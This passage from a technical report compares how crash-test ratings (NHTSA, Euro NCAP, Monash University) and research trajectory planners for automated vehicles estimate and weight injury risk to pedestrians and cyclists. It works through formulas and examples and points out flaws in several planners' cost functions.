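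The tests were due to start with model year 2026, but in September 2025 NHTSA (2025) postponed them to model year 2027. A group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). NHTSA gave the missing procedures as one reason for the delay and also wanted time to finish validation tests on model year 2025 vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*. On that schedule, the first cars with a US pedestrian result reach showrooms in about September 2026.

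### Euro NCAP's points

Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides a car's rating into four stages of 100 points each: Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety. Crash Protection covers injuries to people on both sides of the bodywork:

| Test | Points | Whose injuries count |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal impact | 40 | The car's occupants, less a penalty for harm to another car |
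| Side impact | 35 | The car's occupants |
| Rear impact | 5 | The car's occupants |
| Vulnerable road user impacts | 20 | Pedestrians and cyclists |

A further 30 points in Crash Avoidance depend on whether the car avoids hitting pedestrians and cyclists in the first place.

The 20 points for impacts come from tests in Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impacts Protocol* (2026). Half of them concern the head. Technicians mark a grid on the front of the car, from the hood up to the windshield and its frame, with zones for children and small adults, for adults and for cyclists. They then fire dummy heads at some of the grid points at 40 km/h and compute the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) from the acceleration:

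HIC = max (t₂ − t₁) · ā^2.5

Here ā is the average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, as a multiple of gravity, and the HIC is the highest value the formula gives for any interval of up to 15 milliseconds. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration over the same interval multiplies the HIC by almost six. A grid point scores 1 for a HIC below 650, 0 for 1,700 or more, and 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 in the bands between.

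Testing the whole grid would take hundreds of impact tests, so the manufacturer predicts the result at every point and Euro NCAP checks a random selection. In the protocol's own example, the ten checked points score a total of 7.00, compared with a predicted 6.25, so Euro NCAP multiplies the predicted score for the whole grid by 1.12. After some separate additions, the car has 72.7% of the available points, or 7.27 out of 10.

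The other 10 points concern the pelvis, thigh, knee and shin. Each measurement gets full marks at or below a lower limit, none at or above an upper limit, and a proportional score in between. For the thigh, the limits are bending moments of 390 and 440 newton-metres, so 400 gets 80% of the marks. Euro NCAP's protocol awards these points without calculating a pedestrian's chance of injury, whereas the US formula gives a probability that a decision rule could use directly.

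### Minimum scores

A car's star rating depends on its worst stage. Five stars require 80% in Crash Protection, four require 70%, and so on down to 40% for one star. To give manufacturers time to adapt, the thresholds are lower for Crash Avoidance in 2026 and for Safe Driving in both 2026 and 2027. A car that falls short in one stage can use at most five points from a neighbouring stage, so excellent lane keeping can't make up for poor crash protection.

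Euro NCAP's Crash Protection stage now combines points for protecting occupants and pedestrians into one score. Before 2026, protection of vulnerable road users was one of four separate assessment areas, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Under the new scheme, a car with full marks for occupant protection has 80 points, enough for five stars in that stage even if it scores none for pedestrian protection.

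Two more rules limit this trade. A car can't have five stars if any body region is red. For pedestrians and cyclists, a region is red when every grid point for it is red. A car with fewer than 10 of the 20 impact points also can't earn the 20 points available in Crash Avoidance for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

The second rule has little effect in 2026. A car that loses those 20 points can still score 80 in Crash Avoidance, and five stars require only 70. A car with 75 points for its occupants and 5 for pedestrians could therefore still earn five stars, provided that no region was entirely red. In 2027 the requirement rises to 80, so such a car would need either full marks for everything else in Crash Avoidance, or at least 75 points there and a surplus to borrow from a neighbouring stage. This makes 10 points for pedestrian impacts close to a minimum for five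 stars from 2027.

### The penalty for a harsh front end

A vehicle can also harm people in another car if its front is too stiff or too heavy for theirs. Engineers use the term "compatibility" for a vehicle's ability to crash without causing this harm. In the offset test of Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026), the car collides with a moving trolley whose crushable face represents the front of another car. The rated car can earn 10 points for protecting the adult dummies inside it, but it can lose up to half of those points if its front end is harsh.

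Euro NCAP's *Assessment Modifiers* (2026) bases the penalty on three measurements. Technicians scan the trolley's crushed face to see how unevenly the car dented it, because a stiff beam that punches a deep hole would do the same to another car. They calculate how severe the trolley's deceleration would be for an occupant, on a scale from 25 to 40 times gravity. They also increase the penalty if a load-bearing part of the car penetrates 630 mm into the face. Under the earlier rules of Euro NCAP (2020), deceleration mattered most. A car could lose at most 2 points for an uneven dent alone, but it could lose 8 if the deceleration also reached 40 times gravity.

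The maximum penalty today is 5 points out of 100, compared with 80 points for protecting the car's own occupants. A heavy car also has an advantage in this test, because the lighter trolley's velocity changes more than the car's. The penalty may offset only part of that advantage.

### Monash University's ratings from real crashes

In *Vehicle Safety Ratings Estimated from Police-Reported Crash Data*, Newstead, Rampollard and colleagues at Monash University (2022) rated vehicles on the injuries in Australian and New Zealand crash records from 1987 to 2020. These records include types of collision that laboratory tests don't cover. The study gives separate ratings for harm to a vehicle's own driver and harm to others, and an index that combines the two.

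Crashworthiness is the risk to the vehicle's own driver. It is the product of two rates:

crashworthiness = injury risk × injury severity

Injury risk is the share of drivers in tow-away crashes who are injured, and severity is the share of injured drivers who die or go to hospital. Injury risk averages 18.52% and severity averages 22.40%, so about 4.15% of drivers in such crashes die or go to hospital. The analysis adjusts for the driver's age and sex, the speed limit and other circumstances. Without these adjustments, a vehicle model popular with older drivers would look more dangerous than it is. The analysis excludes passengers because police often record them only if they are hurt.

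Aggressivity is injury risk multiplied by injury severity for the people a vehicle collides with: drivers of other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Police records leave out most unhurt pedestrians, so Newstead and colleagues calculate injury risk from other drivers alone and use data from all four groups only for severity.

The total secondary safety index covers four types of crash: with another light vehicle (1), with no other vehicle (2), with a truck or bus (3), and with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist (4). Its severity part is:

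S = [p₁(s₁ + s₁′) + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + p₄s₄] / (2p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)

Each p is a crash type's share of all crashes, and each s is the share of injured people who die or go to hospital. For the first crash type, s₁ is for the rated vehicle's driver and s₁′ is for the other driver. The injury risk part has the same form but leaves out the fourth crash type. The index is the product of the two parts.

A Finnish index added crashworthiness and aggressivity with equal weight, which Newstead and colleagues question because the right balance depends on which crashes happen. Their index counts a driver's hospital admission the same as a pedestrian's and weights each group by its frequency in crash records. Of all these ratings, it comes closest to the expected-harm rule.

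Its one serious flaw for that purpose is that the multiplication applies the drivers' injury risk to pedestrians too. If a driver has an 18.5% chance of injury and a pedestrian in a recorded crash is almost certain to be hurt, the pedestrian's harm counts at about a fifth of its real size. This may not matter much when ranking car models, since the same distortion affects them all, but in a decision rule it would steer the vehicle towards pedestrians.

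The latest edition, by Rampollard, Keall and colleagues (2025), extends the records to 2023 and rates 867 models for crashworthiness and 777 for aggressivity. It also calculates an Overall Safety rating that includes crash avoidance technology. Monash University's *2025 Used Car Safety Ratings reveal safest second-hand vehicles* (2025) gives 561 models up to five stars on this rating. The 2022 edition describes the idea behind the rating as injury risk times severity times the proportion of crashes that crash avoidance technology fails to prevent, which resembles the pᵢ · hᵢ term in a decision rule.

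IIHS, the US insurers' institute where Monfort and Mueller work, publishes death rates for each vehicle model's own drivers and for the drivers of other vehicles. It divides the deaths by the total years that all vehicles of that model were registered. These rates combine the chance of a crash with the chance of dying in one, so a designer can't use them to estimate hᵢ.

### A pickup and a light car compared

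Of the ten vehicle groups in the 2022 ratings, large SUVs have the best crashworthiness, with 3.06% of drivers killed or admitted to hospital, and light cars have the worst, with 5.55%. A buyer who considered only crashworthiness would choose a large SUV.

The injury formulas of Wang and of Monfort and Mueller can illustrate what happens to everyone else. Suppose a 1,000 kg car and a 2,500 kg pickup each have a head-on crash with a 1,500 kg car, with every vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. Each also hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h. The risks of a MAIS3+ injury are:

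| | Light car | Pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Its own driver | 28% | 4% |
| Driver of the 1,500 kg car | 5% | 33% |
| Pedestrian | 26% | 52% |

The pickup's driver is about seven times safer than the light car's driver, but the pickup is nearly seven times as dangerous to the other driver and twice as dangerous to the pedestrian. Over 100 head-on crashes of this kind, the light car would be involved in about 33 serious injuries to drivers and the pickup in about 37. The pickup's protection of its own driver shifts injuries to the other car's driver and slightly increases the total.

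The calculation gives all three drivers the same interior protection, so the difference between them comes entirely from mass. Real models also differ in age and design. Newstead and colleagues found little or no relationship between crashworthiness and aggressivity, and an older study summarised in Monash University's *Ratings & fleet analysis* also found that vehicles that did well on one did not necessarily do well on the other. Some heavy vehicles probably do well on both, but a crashworthiness rating alone can't identify them.

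A combined index is not guaranteed to penalise a vehicle that is dangerous to others. Newstead and colleagues found that their total index follows crashworthiness more closely than aggressivity, because the rated vehicle's driver counts in three of the four crash types, while other people count in only two.

### Points and moral weights

Euro NCAP's points are a test policy meant to encourage manufacturers to improve particular areas of design, so it would be a mistake to use them as vulnerability weights. Pedestrians and cyclists have 20 of the 100 Crash Protection points for cars, while the scheme for vans gives vulnerable road users 50 points and compatibility another 20. The difference doesn't mean that a pedestrian's broken leg is two and a half times as bad when a van causes it.

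Windshield pillars are stiff and hard to soften, so they score zero unless the manufacturer has built in some protection, such as an external airbag. A grid point on a protected pillar earns 3 points if a head strike at 40 km/h produces a HIC of 1,690. A grid point on the hood earns 0.25 for the same HIC. This twelvefold difference makes sense as an incentive to add protection, but it would be absurd as a measure of harm because the injury measure is identical.

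Points also change only when a result crosses a boundary, however large the improvement. Lowering HIC at a grid point from 1,000 to 999 adds a quarter of a point, while lowering it from 600 to 200 adds nothing. A planner that maximised points would therefore make poor choices about injuries.

Minimum scores are a better thing to borrow. A decision rule could minimise total expected harm, H(x), only among the paths that keep each person's risk below a limit:

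pᵢ(x) · hᵢ(x) ≤ r, for every person i

A limit on the cyclist's risk rules out any path that exceeds it, no matter how many people are in the other car. With a vulnerability weight, enough people in the other car can outweigh the cyclist, however large the weight is. In the earlier example with five people in the other car, the cyclist's risk was 0.00030 in position A and 0.00012 in position B. A limit of 0.00020 would rule out position A even if the other vehicle were a full bus.

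The drawback of this protection is that the rule would choose B even when A would injure far fewer people. The designer also has to decide what the vehicle should do when every path would exceed someone's limit. Still, an equal limit for everyone avoids giving cyclists a special weight. It protects them more often only because they are more often at high risk.

### How well test scores predict injuries

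A high score is useful to a decision rule only if it is associated with fewer injuries on the road. There is good evidence of this for car occupants. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to the institute's crash tests saved 48,352 lives in the US from 1999 to 2024. The estimate compares actual deaths with those expected if the share of vehicles with a good rating had stayed as it was when each test began.

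Pedestrian scores have a weaker record. *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results* (Strandroth and colleagues, 2011) covers about 500 pedestrians in Swedish hospital records. Pedestrians injured by cars with medium scores had a 17% lower risk of at least slight permanent impairment than those injured by cars with low scores, and a 38% lower risk of more serious impairment. The benefit appeared only where the speed limit was 50 km/h or less, and too few cars had high scores to be studied.

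Pastor (2013) found a similar pattern in German police records. When a car with 22 points hit a pedestrian, the chance of death was 0.37%, compared with 0.58% for a car with 5 points. The chance of serious injury was 22.9%, compared with 27.4%, which is only about a sixth lower despite the very large difference in score. Both studies used older versions of the tests, so the 2026 scores may predict injuries better or worse.

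Speed has a larger effect. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, slowing a median-height car from 40 to 30 km/h before it hits a pedestrian reduces the risk of a MAIS3+ injury from 26% to 15%. A planner can change the car's speed at any moment, but not its front end. The pedestrian score could at most make a small correction to the harm estimate for that car model.

### Limits for robots and drones

Robots that work beside people without a fence raise a similar problem at much lower speeds. The specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits on how hard such a robot may press or strike each part of the body. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that this specification is now part of the main industrial robot standard. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that the 2025 standard limits force and pressure separately, because a sharp edge can injure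 someone with little force. The standard also distinguishes contact that clamps a hand or arm from contact that only pushes it away.

The 2016 specification limited clamping force to 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the chest. For most parts of the body, it allowed a brief push to be twice as strong. The standard sets lower limits for more fragile body parts, so it accounts for vulnerability without weighing one worker against another. It also doesn't allow a harder blow to the face in exchange for faster production.

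These numbers appeared in an informative annex to ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, which means they were guidance rather than a requirement. According to ISO, the current standard also excludes places open to the public or to non-working adults. Vehicles on streets encounter children and frail older people, for whom limits designed around working adults may be too high. A car that hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h exerts more force than a gentle push, so a comparable limit for cars would have to restrict speed near people.

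Drone regulators have to consider people who may not know a drone is overhead. Many use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS. SORA gives each flight a ground risk class, which rises with the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. In version 2.5, the class goes up by one for roughly every tenfold increase in population density. A drone less than a metre across and flying at up to 25 metres per second is in class 5 over an area with 1,000 people per square kilometre. Operators must provide more evidence of safety for flights in a higher class.

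The operator can lower the class by one or two if most of the people below are inside buildings that the drone is unlikely to penetrate. This credit for shelter adjusts the estimate of harm for vulnerability. Someone outdoors adds more to the risk than someone indoors only because the person indoors has a roof that would stop the drone.

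## Planners that compute a risk for each road user

A trajectory planner has to estimate harm every time it compares paths, using whatever its sensors have detected, whereas a safety rating scores a car once, before anyone drives it on the road. Researchers have built several planners that calculate a separate risk for each road user. The designs differ mainly in the step at which they account for vulnerability.

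One of the best-documented planners that compute a risk for each road user comes from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger and colleagues published its formulas and code, so anyone can work out how each part of the decision rule affects a cyclist.

### The Munich planner's risk estimate

For each path it generates, the planner calculates the risk to each road user. It sorts the paths into four categories by how well they meet its requirements, scores the paths in the highest non-empty category, and picks the one with the lowest score.

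A neural network predicts the most likely path of each other road user, with a normal distribution around it to represent the other places that road user might be. The planner uses this distribution and the shapes of the two road users to calculate the probability p of a collision at each future moment.

The harm H runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The planner first works out the delta-v of road user A in a collision with road user B:

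Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The result goes into a logistic curve:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from NHTSA's crash records, separately for protected road users such as car occupants and unprotected ones such as pedestrians and cyclists. The planner uses these separate constants to account for vulnerability when it estimates injury.

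The formula leaves out age, sex and the number of people in a vehicle. A full car therefore counts the same as a car with only a driver, which favours cyclists. In the earlier example with five people in the other car, the expected-harm rule narrowly chose the position closer to the cyclist. If the other car counted as one person, the same rule would clearly choose the position further from the cyclist.

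The risk to road user i on path u is the highest value that the product reaches at any moment:

Rᵢ(u) = maxₜ pᵢ(u, t) · Hᵢ(u, t)

Adding up the risk at each moment would count the same possible collision many times, because a cyclist who is in danger now is usually still in danger a tenth of a second later. Using only the worst moment avoids this but ignores how long the danger lasts, so a quick pass and a long ride alongside get the same risk if their worst moments are equally bad.

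### The risk limit and the cost function

The planner has a maximum acceptable risk, and it uses a path that exceeds this limit only if no other path is available. If overtaking a cyclist is too risky, the vehicle has to stay behind. For its own vehicle, the planner combines the risks of collisions with different road users as 1 − Π(1 − R), so two risks of 1% combine to 1.99%. It doesn't do this for anyone else, presumably because it has no way to determine what other dangers a cyclist faces.

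Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the limit. They suggest the safety level of human drivers as a first indication, but think the public would expect automated vehicles to be much safer than that.

Among the paths that meet all the requirements, the planner minimises the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost, which rises as progress slows. If no path meets them, it ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost alone. The risk cost is:

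J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

The weights w set the importance of each term. With n road users, the terms are:

J_B = (1/n) · Σᵢ Rᵢ (total risk, as an average)

J_E = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs (inequality)

J_M = (maxᵢ Hᵢ)^γ, with γ ≥ 1 (worst case)

J_R = Σᵢ rᵢ·Rᵢ, with rᵢ at least 0 and less than 1 (responsibility)

The first example of the car between a cyclist and another car shows how these terms behave. The cyclist's harm was 0.30 and the other car's was 0.02. If the other car counts as one road user and the automated car is left out because it is empty, the terms are:

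| | Position A (nearer the cyclist) | Position B (nearer the car) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.000300 | 0.000120 |
| Other car's risk | 0.000008 | 0.000024 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.000154 | 0.000072 |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.000292 | 0.000096 |
| Worst case, J_M, with γ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Average risk and inequality both favour position B. The inequality term favours it because the cyclist's risk is by far the higher, but the term would also fall if the car's occupants were put in more danger and the cyclist were no safer.

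The worst-case term is the same in both positions because it contains no probability. A collision with the cyclist would be the worst outcome in either case, however unlikely. On this term alone, a path with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a harm of 0.29 would score better than one with a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.30. With γ at 1, the worst-case term is almost 2,000 times as large as the average risk in position A, so small differences in harm would outweigh everything else. Geisslinger and colleagues included the exponent γ to shrink the term. In this example, an exponent of about 7 would bring the two terms to a similar size, but the worst-case term would still not depend on probability.

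Averaging causes a different problem, because it makes a cyclist's protection depend on how many bystanders the sensors detect. Suppose that 18 more people are in view, none of them at any risk. Moving from A to B protects the cyclist as much as before, but it now lowers the average risk by only 0.000008 instead of 0.000082. The inequality term shrinks by a similar factor, while the comfort and mobility terms stay the same. If the move adds 0.00005 to the comfort term, the planner makes it when the 18 people are absent but stays close to the cyclist when they are present. Geisslinger and colleagues chose averages so that the size of each term would not depend on the number of road users. A plain sum would avoid the problem with bystanders.

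The terms can also conflict. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite a 2023 comment by Kirchmair and Paulo, who argued that the Munich planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles may oppose each other in some scenarios. The table shows a mild case, in which two terms favour one position and the third favours none. When terms favour different positions, the choice depends on their weights, which the formulas don't specify.

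### A vulnerability weight in all but name

The responsibility term reduces the cost of risk to people who are responsible for it. If it is an average like the total-risk term, the two combine into:

w_B · (J_B − J_R) = (w_B/n) · Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ)·Rᵢ

Each person's risk is multiplied by (1 − rᵢ). A person with a responsibility of 0.2 counts for 80% of someone with none.

A road user can acquire responsibility by breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates the area that each person could reach legally and assigns them responsibility for a possible collision outside it. A driver who could run into the vehicle in front also bears responsibility, as in an insurance claim. Finally, every motorised road user, whatever their behaviour, gets a small responsibility that depends on mass, on the grounds that heavy vehicles bring most of the danger into traffic.

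The planner therefore discounts a careful car driver's risk but counts a careful cyclist's in full. Relative to the driver, the cyclist has a weight of 1/(1 − r), which is 1.25 if r is 0.2. The harm estimate already accounts for the cyclist's lack of protection, so this extra weight is in effect a vulnerability weight. It differs from an explicit one mainly for motorcyclists, whose risk it discounts because they are motorised, even though they are easy to injure.

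A small responsibility can change a close decision. In the example with five people in the other car, if the rule counts all five, the positions tie when that car's occupants have a responsibility of 0.10. Any higher value moves the automated car away from the cyclist. Poszler and colleagues suggested valence factors of 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for motor vehicles, which correspond to a responsibility of 0.375. In the full Munich planner, the discount affects only the total-risk term, so its influence also depends on the weights given to inequality and worst-case harm.

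The published formula for the responsibility term is a plain sum, not divided by n. Taken literally, it gives each person's risk a coefficient of 1/n − rᵢ, which is negative whenever rᵢ is greater than 1/n. With ten road users, the planner could lower its cost function by putting a person with a responsibility of 0.2 in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner never aims to increase the risk of responsible road users, so they must intend both terms to be averages. Anyone who reimplements the planner from the paper should check this term.

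### What 2,000 simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so they compared only the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

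People outside the vehicle had much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, and risk fell most for vulnerable road users. The vehicle's own risk was similar with both. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the automated vehicle, in which the vulnerable users' risk fell by more than the vehicle's rose. Vulnerable road users still bore more risk than anyone else, because a collision hurts them more.

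The collisions in the simulations mostly fit this pattern, but the harm to vulnerable road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the similarity to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The lower risk scores are therefore better supported than any reduction in injuries. Comparing the planners on these scores also gives the ethical planner an advantage, because the scores come from the same kind of risk estimate that it minimises.

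The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the test. They gave the other terms equal weights, only as an example. The results therefore can't show whether a discount for motorised road users helps. They suggest that a planner can reduce risk to pedestrians and cyclists without such a discount, if it estimates their injuries and takes those injuries into account when choosing a trajectory.

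### Planners that rank road users

A designer can also rank people by priority. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes Ethical Valence Theory for situations in which every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. Each road user has a claim on the vehicle, which is stronger the more harm they face, and a "valence", a rank based on how acceptable society would find it to protect them.

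In the example ranking, pedestrians aged 18 or under come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. A child in a car therefore outranks a 40-year-old on foot. Evans and colleagues offer this only as one possible ranking and leave the choice of criteria open.

Vulnerability also enters the harm estimate:

h = c_vul · Δv, where c_vul = 1 / (1 − P(MAIS3+))

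The multiplier c_vul is meant to represent how easily the collision injures a person, but in the paper's worked example it is about 1.11 for both a pedestrian and the people in a car. The pedestrian, whose speed changes by 14.1 m/s (51 km/h), has a harm of 15.7. The people in the car, which hits a wall with almost the same change in speed, have a harm of 15.8. At that speed, Monfort and Mueller's injury formula gives a pedestrian a 43% chance of a MAIS3+ injury, while the formula in Wang's report for NHTSA gives a car occupant a 14% chance. The pedestrian's extra protection in Ethical Valence Theory therefore comes almost entirely from the rank.

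The designer selects a "moral profile" that determines how much the rank counts. Under "risk-averse altruism", the vehicle protects the highest-ranked person unless its own passengers would face a severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless someone of higher rank would face a severe risk. In the worked example, the vehicle can hit an oncoming car, a wall or a young pedestrian, who has the highest rank. At 54 km/h, hitting the wall would be severe for the passengers, so the vehicle hits the pedestrian under the altruistic profile and the wall under the egoistic one. At 27 km/h, the choices are reversed. Under the altruistic profile, a pedestrian's top rank therefore gives no protection at the speeds where a collision is most likely to kill.

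*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes an earlier planner that uses a lexicographic ranking: it ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order. A lower-ranked person's risk matters only when the planner is choosing between paths that are equally safe for everyone ranked above. If cyclists come first, then under this rule the vehicle should accept any increase in risk to a bus full of people in exchange for a one-in-a-billion reduction in a cyclist's risk. This is equivalent to giving the cyclist an infinite vulnerability weight. A designer could soften the rule by treating small differences in risk as ties, but deciding how small they must be would bring back the problem of choosing a weight.

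### Planners that learn from data

A planner can also use a much more detailed injury estimate. In *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on US crash records to predict a driver's injuries from the collision speed, angle and point of impact, the seat belts and airbags, and the driver's characteristics. The planner multiplies the probability of each of four injury levels by a severity weight and adds the results, the same method used to combine several injury curves into one harm figure. In the last second before a crash, it looks for the steering and braking that give the lowest total.

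Wang and colleagues tested the planner on reconstructions of 200 real crashes between cars. When the planner took control of one vehicle half a second before impact, it reduced the injury score by a median of 29.4% compared with the human drivers. When both vehicles used the planner and exchanged data, they avoided 55.5% of the crashes.

In one crash, the two vehicles lowered their combined injury score by 40.6%. One driver's score fell by 63.6% and the other's rose by 23.1%. An expected-harm rule permits harm to one person to rise if the total falls, but a limit on each person's risk might not.

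The model predicts injuries only to drivers, so a pedestrian would add nothing to the score. Wang and colleagues warn that a planner that protected only its own occupants might steer into pedestrians or cyclists, because hitting them would leave the occupants unhurt. They recommend extending the model to everyone involved. Until someone does, a planner that used it would be more dangerous to people outside the car, because the model accounts in detail for how a car protects its driver.

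Li and Okhrin instead trained a planner by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn the most reward. They used 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo. They also set a limit, separate from the reward, on a risk score that used the Munich harm model and the Munich terms for total risk, inequality and worst-case harm, but no responsibility term.

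They tested it on 75 other scenarios. With the strictest cost limit, the version that considered everybody had an average risk score of 0.071 for other road users, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a version without any risk cost. It also had the lowest risk for its own vehicle. But the scores varied widely between scenarios, and with the loosest limit the selfish version protected its own vehicle slightly better.

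Li and Okhrin say that they treat all road users equally and that a designer could add weights for vulnerable ones. Their cost function does treat road users equally, but their reward function subtracts 15 points for a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for a collision with a vehicle, whatever the impact speed. This difference adds a further preference for vulnerable road users, on top of the harm estimate. The points are probably training settings rather than considered moral weights, since the function also subtracts 15 for driving off the road, but they can still affect how the car drives.

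The planner by Tolksdorf and colleagues could account for vulnerability through its estimate of how severe a collision would be for each party. In their tests, severity depended on kinetic energy, and they used nearly the same speeds for both sides to keep the comparison fair. The differences between road users came mainly from uncertainty about where the others would go. The automated car merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed and took a larger gap behind them. The planner therefore gave extra room to people whom the car might surprise, which is a reasonable aim but differs from protecting people who are easy to injure.

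Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for treating risk as the same from every road user's perspective. The criticism is correct for uncertainty, which the planner estimates only from its own vehicle's position, but not for severity, because the planner's harm formula gives each party in a collision its own delta-v and has a separate curve for unprotected people.

### Risk penalties in patents

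Company planners are harder to examine. Teller and Lombrozo (2015), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, a patent granted to Google, describe how a vehicle could decide whether to move in order to see better. If a truck is blocking its view of a traffic light, for instance, it might change lanes. The vehicle estimates the value of the information it would gain, such as 100 points for knowing the colour of the light, multiplied by a 90% chance of seeing it. It compares this with a risk cost:

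risk cost = Σ (probability of a bad event × magnitude of the event)

The bad events include collisions with other vehicles and with pedestrians. A magnitude alone doesn't show whether it includes a vulnerability weight, and the same is true of the penalty figures that Goodall reproduces.

The patent also allows a greater magnitude for hitting a police car or an ambulance than for hitting another vehicle. It counts annoyance to passengers as a bad event too, in the same sum as injuries, so enough annoyance could outweigh a small risk to a pedestrian. The Munich harm model counts only injuries to people.

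Waymo later obtained a patent with the same title and a very similar method (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022). Companies patent many ideas that they never use, so neither patent shows how Google's or Waymo's cars make decisions. Both patents also cover only movements that improve the vehicle's view.

### People the software misses

All these planners can include only the road users they detect. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the cyclist's risk is left out of the sum, and no vulnerability weight can correct that. The Munich planner's collision probabilities account only for errors in predicting movement, and Li and Okhrin assume that perception is reliable. Their planner's input also has room for only eight vehicles and four pedestrians and cyclists, so a fifth pedestrian on a crowded pavement can't influence its decision.

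Misclassifying a road user can be almost as bad. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) quotes US investigators on a fatal crash in which a self-driving car's software labelled a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The Munich planner would give a pedestrian labelled "vehicle" the injury curve for protected road users. At 40 km/h, the earlier injury formulas give a risk of 26% for a pedestrian and 0.7% for an occupant in a head-on crash between identical cars, so the error would be far too large for a vulnerability weight of 1.6 to offset.

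Ordinary accuracy scores can hide such errors. In a street scene that Volk and colleagues use as an example, a detector finds five of nine road users. Its precision is 100%, because everything it reports is really there, but one of the people it misses is a cyclist on a possible collision course. Their own metric multiplies a detector's score by a factor for the worst miss:

| Likely result of hitting the missed road user | Factor |
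|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injury | 0.75 |
| Serious injury | 0.5 |
| Death | 0 |

The factor depends on the impact speed and on whether the missed person is a vulnerable road user. In the example, the detector's score falls to zero.

The metric can change which detector looks better. On one set of real recordings, the Faster-RCNN network had a higher average precision than YOLOv3, 0.64 to 0.51, but a slightly lower safety score, 0.46 to 0.48. Both networks are old, so these scores are weak evidence about current vehicles. The reversal is still a reason for developers to test detectors separately on the people whom a missed detection would hurt most.

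Detection of children needs to be tested separately. The metric puts all pedestrians and cyclists in one category, so it wouldn't show whether a detector misses children more often than adults. If a detector did, children would be less protected under any of these planners, whatever weight the designer gave to them.

Designers can also take vulnerability into account before the planner runs. *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, by Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues, proposes directing a vehicle's laser scanner according to how bad it would be to miss something in each area. The scanner would give priority to a pedestrian crossing, because missing a pedestrian there would be much worse than missing a distant vehicle. This may protect pedestrians more than a larger weight in the planner, since it makes the vehicle more likely to detect them.

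### When uncertainty looks like danger

Even when the software detects a person correctly, its risk estimate depends heavily on how much uncertainty it assigns to that person's next movement. Suppose a car would hit a cyclist who moved 1.5 m sideways, and the cyclist's predicted sideways position follows a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m, the probability of a collision is about 1 in 3.5 million. If it is 0.5 m, the probability is about 1 in 740, which is more than 4,000 times higher.

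Overconfident predictions therefore make people look safer than they are. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the Munich group's prediction network in their simulations and found that it often made physically impossible predictions with too little uncertainty, particularly for the first moments of a prediction. They switched to a simpler model whenever a prediction required an implausible acceleration. If a network is overconfident about cyclists and cautious about cars, the planner will drive too close to cyclists even if its injury estimates are perfect.

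Li and Okhrin's collision formula has a different fault, which is that it overstates the risk when the other person's position is very uncertain. It calculates the probability of a collision as e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the vehicle's planned position and the other person's predicted position, divided by the prediction's spread. At a distance of 1 m, a spread of 0.5 m gives a probability of 14%, and a spread of 2 m gives 88%. But the probability should fall once the spread is large, because a cyclist who could be almost anywhere is less likely to be in the car's way than one who is probably close to it.

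The formula also applies only if the outlines of the two road users overlap on their most likely paths. Otherwise, the probability is zero. Passing a cyclist with 10 cm to spare therefore has the same estimated risk as passing with 2 m, so the cost function does not reward leaving more room.

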